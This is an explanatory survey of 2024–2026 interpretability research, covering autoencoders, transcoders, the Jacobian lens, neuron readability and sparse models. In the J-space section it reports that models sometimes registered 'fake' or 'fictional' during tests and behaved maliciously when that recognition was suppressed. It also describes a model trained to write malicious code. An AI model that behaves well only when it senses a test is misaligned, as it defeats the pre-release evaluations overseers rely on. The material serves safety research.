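The autoencoder keeps the "recipe" feature and rebuilds the hidden state as 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). The squared error is (−0.3)² + 0.4² = 0.25, about 6 percent of the hidden state's squared length of 4.25.

An analyst would conclude that the text is a recipe. But 1.3 times the "French text" feature plus 1.6 times the "mentions a dog" feature rebuilds the same hidden state exactly, and an autoencoder that could use two features might produce that combination instead. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

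The features also come without names. Researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model describe what the texts share. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automatic interpretability score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Early results were encouraging. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), the first studies found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers. By 2024, researchers had trained autoencoders on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

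### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder lists what is in a hidden state but doesn't explain how the model computed it. To follow one feature through an MLP, a researcher would have to trace its effect on thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed avoiding this with transcoders in 2024. A transcoder has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input *x* and learns to predict the MLP's output *y*:

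*ŷ* = *D* TopK(*Ex* + *b*) + *c*

Training reduces the squared error ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² between the MLP's output *y* and the transcoder's output *ŷ*. The transcoder can then replace the MLP, using a few active features instead of thousands of neurons that each respond to several unrelated concepts.

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *a*ₘ lists the feature activity at layer *m*, and *D*ₘ→ₙ holds those features' directions for layer *n*, the predicted MLP output at layer *n* is:

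*ŷ*ₙ = Σ *D*ₘ→ₙ *a*ₘ, summed over all layers *m* up to *n*

They replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model this way. With 10 million features, the new version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original on its own, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

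They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of what contributed to the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the added corrections and the possible next tokens. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting them. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A "capital" feature contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and a correction contributes 0.2, so "Texas" supplies 60 percent of the total of 2.5.

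Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues say that ordinary neurons can replace transcoder features in this procedure, an option that gained support in 2026.

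### What circuit tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The attribution graph contained a two-step path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

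The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its explanation on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain.

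Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing those features affected the final word only if the change was made at the line break. The model therefore seems to have selected possible rhymes in advance. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the relevant features.

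Lindsey and colleagues selected these successes from a larger set of attempts. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts the graphs captured only a small part of the computation. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

Some of the checks are also weaker than they look, because the procedure for altering features holds earlier layers fixed, which makes certain effects agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. A cross-layer transcoder may also misrepresent the number of steps in the model's computation. If the model computes one feature from another and then uses it to compute a third, the transcoder can sometimes skip the middle feature and write the result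 directly to a later layer. Training encourages this because it penalizes the transcoder for activating more features.

### Competition from linear probes and random features

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. They compared detectors that used autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources, including some with new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training).

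The linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. No single autoencoder feature could separate the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state instead of the original, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

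The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One feature seemed to detect question marks, and it was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless ones included questions. The team removed this difference before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws about as well with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues made autoencoder research a lower priority but kept using autoencoders as one tool among several.

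Harmful intent may not be a single feature in the model. To test whether autoencoders can find features that do exist, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variation in the hidden states, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and those were nearly all common ones. The fourth, the top-k version, recovered 43 percent, and 99.9 percent in an easier test where all features were equally common.

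They then trained autoencoders on real models while keeping parts of them random. In one baseline, the features' directions never changed from their random starting values. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A third baseline fixed the encoder. Korznikov and colleagues summarize the results as follows:

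| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For example, the last measure tests whether editing features can make a model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

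Many of the closest matches came from the baseline whose directions could change, which was only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training could therefore move these features considerably toward useful directions. With completely fixed directions, the autoencoders explained only 58 percent of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts.

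The study still shows that a good label or a successful edit is weak evidence for a feature, since partly random features can have both. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the whole approach. They did not test transcoders.

### A test on a model with known parts

Researchers can't mark a tool's answers without knowing the right ones. In October 2026 Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, described a language model built to supply them. It has five layers and a hidden state of 256 numbers, and it learned from 4.9 billion tokens of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output at any position:

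MLP(*x*) = *V*out TopK(ReLU(*V*in *x*))

Each neuron adds its own direction, a column of *V*out, in proportion to its activity. The researchers therefore know exactly which directions make up every output. (OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers limit the number of connections instead of the number of active neurons.)

Knowing the parts is more useful if people can understand them, so the researchers scored 100 neurons for interpretability and got an average of 0.866. An ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605, and one with equally wide MLPs scored 0.667, so most of the improvement came from sparsity, not width. The researchers also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons and found a specific meaning for each. One responded to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

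Small groups of these neurons could reproduce individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 98 percent. With all but 11 MLP neurons switched off, the model still gave "eat" about 95 percent of that probability. Switching off only those 11 cut the full model's probability to a fifth. The researchers found such circuits for 15 of the 16 prompts they tried, with a median size of 12 neurons.

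To measure the cost of sparsity, they trained 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons. If *M* is the number of neurons divided by the size of the hidden state, and *K* is the number that can be active, the loss roughly followed:

loss = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 therefore requires MLPs about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss (8 raised to the power 0.015 ÷ 0.038). Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina take this as a sign that larger readable models may be practical. However, the 2.3 figure compares two sparse models. Their main sparse model had 8,192 neurons in each MLP, while the ordinary model that matched it had only 1,024. A program has to score all 8,192 neurons before choosing eight, so the sparse MLP needs about four times as much arithmetic as the ordinary one, even if the program skips the inactive neurons afterwards.

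For the main test, the researchers trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer. They gave both tools the true number of features and the true *K*, values that nobody knows for an ordinary model. For each neuron, they found the learned direction closest to its real output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was also 3.8 times the transcoder's, even though the transcoder had the harder task of predicting the output from the input, while the autoencoder received the output. The transcoder still did better when they changed *K* and when they tried two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

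The conditions were nearly ideal for the autoencoder, since the neurons' real directions were among the solutions available to it. Like the toy autoencoder that confused a French text about a dog with a recipe, it apparently found other solutions that rebuilt the output fairly well. Its score is still better than chance, which by a rough calculation is about 0.24 for 8,192 random directions in a space of this size.

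The transcoder's score isn't very high either, since a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The score is an average, so the transcoder may have found every neuron approximately, or some exactly and others not at all. The transcoder was less accurate for the input patterns that activate the neurons, with a similarity of 0.564. Transcoders for commercial models may do worse, because the transcoders' designers have to guess the number of features and the models' MLPs don't have a matching sparse form. The study is a good reason to prefer transcoders, but it also suggests that attribution graphs are built from rather inaccurate features.

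To study how mixed neurons arise, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, which has 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of what each ordinary neuron represented, and each sparse neuron's role was concentrated in about 20 ordinary neurons. One ordinary neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

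The ordinary neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled matches. This is evidence for superposition outside hand-made examples, since the sparse features came from training on language. But the researchers forced the smaller MLP to compress a sparse one, so they showed that compression can produce mixed neurons without showing that it did so in ordinary models. A small model trained on children's stories also has few of the abstract features that matter most in a commercial model.

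### Anthropic's J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a different way to read hidden states, called the Jacobian lens. It is designed to find words that a model represents but doesn't write. In an example from Neuronpedia's online demonstration, *Jacobian lens*, a user asks a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing down any steps, though it has presumably represented "spider" along the way.

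An older method, the logit lens, takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. This works poorly in early layers, where the model represents information differently. The Jacobian lens translates the hidden state first. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For each layer *n*, the researchers measured how small changes in the hidden state *h*ₙ affected the final hidden states at the same position and later ones, then averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

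*J*ₙ = average of ∂*h*final ÷ ∂*h*ₙ

word scores = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₙ*h*ₙ))

*W* is the model's usual final matrix, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result is a ranking of the words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Every word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the hidden states that are combinations of a few of these directions (usually no more than 25).

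In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither appeared in the output. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it, and when they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

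The J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in hidden states, but it strongly affects what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts of two concepts put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the outside parts. The method partly explains this difference, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words.

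*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, found the experiments on multi-step reasoning more persuasive. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model has to identify France before Paris. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate answer (France) had a larger effect than swapping the final one (Paris), so the lens wasn't just finding the final answer early. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the main results on an open Qwen model, though with Qwen the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. By November 2026, other researchers were also using the lens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used it to interpret directions in hidden states.

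Anthropic also tried the lens in safety audits. On some tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space even though the model hadn't said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These results matter for assessments before release because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass and still be dangerous.

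The reviewer was more cautious about these experiments. Suppressing "fake" also makes a model less likely to write the word, which could change its later behaviour whether or not it had recognized a test. The reviewer considered the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and hoped to see its findings in Anthropic's future model cards, the reports that accompany its releases. A reader who replied to the review had tested whether the lens could detect models that used hints without saying so. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts, a difference too small to meet the standard the reader had set in advance.

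Anthropic hasn't abandoned the older tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, described work on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

### Cost and coverage

Training one of these tools takes far less computation than training the model it explains. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder for a single layer of a small model in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take about 312 processor-hours, or more if researchers try several settings, as they usually do. Ameisen and colleagues say that cross-layer transcoders require significant computation up front, but researchers can reuse one for any number of prompts.

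The Jacobian lens takes less computation because it requires no training. In Anthropic's own tests, fitting it to 10 texts worked almost as well as using 1,000. The reviewer's team fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight H200 processors, using four texts, although they checked the result only lightly. The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

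It is harder to say how much behaviour the tools leave unexplained, because the share of variation they capture in a hidden state is a poor guide to the share of behaviour they explain. A good autoencoder may miss only 15 percent of the variation, but that can include information a detector of harmful requests needs. The J-space accounts for a small share of the variation but has a large effect on what the model reports. The transcoder's 50 percent agreement on next tokens is closer to a measure of behaviour, but it doesn't cover why attention heads select the information they do. By any of these measures, nobody has a complete explanation of even one commercial model.

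### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model through its internal parts and their interactions. In the 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the field was pursuing the wrong goal. They compared large models to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and wrote that an explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out too much. They also thought years of work had produced few practical results, and they preferred to study broad patterns in hidden states instead of tracing small parts.

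Potts (2025) replied to sceptics in general in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts thinks neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. That is a good reason to expect progress, since anyone with a network's weights can repeat an experiment exactly. It doesn't answer the objection about length, because a system can be completely open to inspection and still have no short explanation. Potts also points to practical benefits. For example, finding the circuit that copies "Sally" after "Aunt" helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers.

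Potts conceded, though, that interpretability didn't yet have a success story in safety. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. Its developers fixed it by changing the later training and the model's instructions, and as far as the public knows, no study of its internals contributed. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

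Smith and colleagues took a position between the two. They doubted that autoencoders would find a model's true concepts, or even that such concepts exist, but thought an imperfect explanation could still help someone debug a model or detect deception. They planned to study how models differ from one another, models trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, meaning work on practical tasks, from ambitious interpretability, meaning work toward a complete account of the mechanism.

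The results so far favour the pragmatic approach. Circuit tracing succeeded on about a quarter of prompts, and in the Sparse Transformer even the better tool recovered known parts only roughly, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about a complete account. For detecting a known problem, the linear probe is a simpler method that takes little compute and is hard to beat. But a probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. Autoencoders and the Jacobian lens can reveal a problem that nobody had thought of, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data, and they don't have to be right every time if researchers can check the results in another way.

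## The 2026 argument that ordinary neurons are readable after all

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they thought a network's own neurons were too mixed to read. Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued that it was mostly mistaken in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls his argument a working hypothesis. If he is right, ordinary models already consist of readable parts, and there is less reason to replace them with transparent designs.

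### Cars, cats and a V shape

The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to only one feature. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he found it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

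The two explanations make different predictions. A V-shape detector should respond to a V in a picture with no cat or car, and should mostly ignore a cat photographed so that no V is visible. A neuron that stores cats and cars separately should respond to the cat and ignore the V. These tests matter because almost any two objects have some shape in common, and a person who looks only at the pictures that activate a neuron most can usually find one. Even if the V explanation passes, the neuron's response alone doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat, so later layers have to combine the V with other evidence.

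Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published example.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers who first studied the network could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept its size and training data the same but added newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, and he judged 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while neurons in larger versions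 covered particular kinds of car. Under superposition, neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect more and more related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its uses were unrelated.

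### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron in an older model, GPT-2, then used that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron responded to each token. Researchers later used much the same method for autoencoder features. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable. In a small Anthropic model studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

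The new essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. A neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two directions poles and counts them separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

The models, the tools and the standard all changed between the 1.7 and 90 percent figures, so the difference doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become. OpenAI's explanations had to predict a neuron's activity. The newer figure rests on a judgement about whether a neuron's uses belong together, and Cammarata says it depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which could count as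 one job or three. Counting positive and negative poles separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two readable poles.

Automatic explanations can also make neurons look more mixed than they are. A tool that used only earlier text found seemingly unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, which was often detecting that the next word was "boat". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

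Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

### What Goodfire measured next

Cammarata says models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results. The detailed measurements Goodfire published in November come from a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so his claim about neural networks in general is still an extrapolation.

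In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons in this model's experts, which are small MLPs that a router chooses among for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

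AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of a switched-off neuron repaired 73 percent of the damage that the team considered repairable.
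- A model wrote new text to match the description, and the neurons fired more strongly than they had anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

Other researchers had already found neurons more useful than expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. They also found small groups of neurons for single steps of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state.

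In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their active features in late layers were close copies of single neurons. The other features varied more between training runs. The transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately and picked out finer concepts, but the original MLPs with their weaker neurons removed were a more faithful replacement.

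The 2.9 percent result looks less impressive beside results from other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire had also left one always-active expert out of its count. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons, not 7.8 percent.

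### Objections from Potts, Hilton and Nanda

Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had defended interpretability research against sceptics in 2025, dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thought it used the word "readable" too loosely.

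Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the hypothesis was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire's measurements, published three weeks after these objections, partly address the objection that the idea is only a hunch. They don't resolve Hilton's objection, because his figure and Cammarata's can both be true. Readable neurons would be like variable names in a decompiled program, and someone would still have to work out what the program does with those variables.

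The connections between readable parts can mislead too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses large weights between features that never appear together in real text. A person reading these weights would think that one feature affects the other, though the connection is useless or even harmful to the model.

### Readable examples and complete explanations

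Goodfire's evidence is mostly about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activity is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are most precise in those ranges. A complete explanation would also have to predict what a neuron does the rest of the time.

Even for strong activations, 95 percent accuracy can mean many false positives. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 out of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge will identify 95 of the 100 passages, but it will also pick 495 of the 9,900 in which the neuron doesn't fire. Only about one in six of its positive predictions will be right.

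A stricter test would replace every neuron's activity, whether strong or weak, with values predicted from its description and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Testing neurons one at a time can't show how the errors add up. The test should also include unfamiliar texts. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an original purpose of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on a new jailbreak. Goodfire's specially written texts are a step in this direction, but they test whether a neuron fires on text that matches its description, not whether it also fires on text that doesn't.

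### Looking for readable pieces in the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into simple pieces, without assuming that the readable parts of the model are its neurons. The model should need only a few of these pieces for any one input. The first of two versions from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated how much each piece contributed to an output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called it impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Their stochastic version tests pieces by randomly removing parts of them, but they demonstrated it only on toy models.

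Its successor adds deliberate attempts to make the decomposition fail. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call it adversarial parameter decomposition. It works as follows:

1. A program writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, *W* ≈ Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ. Each piece measures how much of one direction, *v*ᵢ, is present in its input, and writes a proportional amount of another direction, *u*ᵢ.
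2. A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. The program weakens the less important pieces. It multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1, choosing some of these numbers at random and searching for others that do as much damage as possible.
4. It adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce a weighted sum of five penalties:

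*total = β₁ × adversarial error + β₂ × random error + β₃ × importance + β₄ × frequency + β₅ × remainder*

The two errors measure how much the altered model's predictions differ from the original's. The importance penalty reduces the number of pieces the model needs for each input. The frequency penalty discourages pieces that serve several functions, and the last penalty shrinks the part of the weights that the pieces don't account for.

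The search for damage also finds pieces that cancel each other. Suppose one piece adds 2 to the score for "dog" and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant in a simpler test. Removing only one changes the score by 2, which shows that the model is using both.

The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 stayed in use, with an average of 205 needed at each position. To judge the result, they asked how much of the original model's pretraining would have produced an equally good model:

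| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces active | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 is less than 5 percent, yet it cancels nearly three quarters of this model's pretraining. Goodfire's 2.9 percent could therefore also hide a large loss of ability, although the relationship between loss and pretraining will differ in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

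The decomposition withstands mild attacks better than strong ones. After 20 steps of searching for damaging changes, the altered model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original's (0 means identical), and the model still wrote partly sensible text. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but they admit that this one is "clearly not at all robust" at that level.

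Parameter decomposition has two advantages over transcoders. It works on attention as well as MLPs, and has found computations that several attention heads share. Its pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights, so a researcher who understands a piece can edit the model itself. Bushnaq and colleagues edited their model's weights by hand this way to change how it predicts emotions. Their decomposition also needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods with the same objectives.

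Their results give Cammarata some support. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that the method found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas heavy superposition should have produced more. Linsefors, who worked on the method, expects superposition in the hidden state but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. But the count depends on how accurate the decomposition is, and the model loses much of its performance when it runs on only the pieces the method identifies as necessary.

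### What follows for replacement

If Cammarata is right, developers can get readable neurons without training a special model or using extra compute. A transparent design would then need some other advantage, such as fewer active parts or names fixed in advance. His InceptionV1 result is itself a kind of replacement, since he changed the architecture and retrained the network. It suggests that ordinary improvements can make a model more readable without making it larger, though he has retrained only an image recognition network to show this.

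If he is wrong and the descriptions fail on weak activations or unfamiliar texts, researchers will still need tools to untangle existing models. Transcoder features are rather inaccurate, and the largest model Goodfire has split into parameter pieces is about 500 times smaller than the Qwen models in its neuron studies. The case for designing readable models would then be much stronger.

Such designs would be useful even if every neuron had a perfect label. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, far more than a person could follow. A model that did the same work with a few hundred would be much easier to understand.

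## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers: readable circuits at a high price

Each neuron in an ordinary model is connected to thousands of others, so even a person who can read every neuron can't easily follow how they work together. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models with many more neurons, each connected to only a few dozen others. The full paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. These replacement models contain some of the clearest circuits anyone has found in a language model, but they need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

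### Training a model with few connections

The models have much the same design as GPT-2, except that nearly all their weights are zero. Most of them have eight layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. They learn from Python code that other OpenAI models wrote, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Training works as follows:

1. The model starts out dense. After each passage of text, the training program updates all the weights in the usual way.
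2. The program then keeps only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.
3. It gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.
4. It continues training with that number fixed.

A connection the program has removed can come back. Suppose a matrix can keep two weights, and its entries after an update are 0.90, −0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The program keeps the first two and sets the others to zero. If the next update moves the last entry from 0 to 0.06 and barely changes the rest, that entry replaces the −0.05.

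At several points in each layer, the models also keep only about a quarter of their activations and set the rest to zero. OpenAI's researchers found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and readability.

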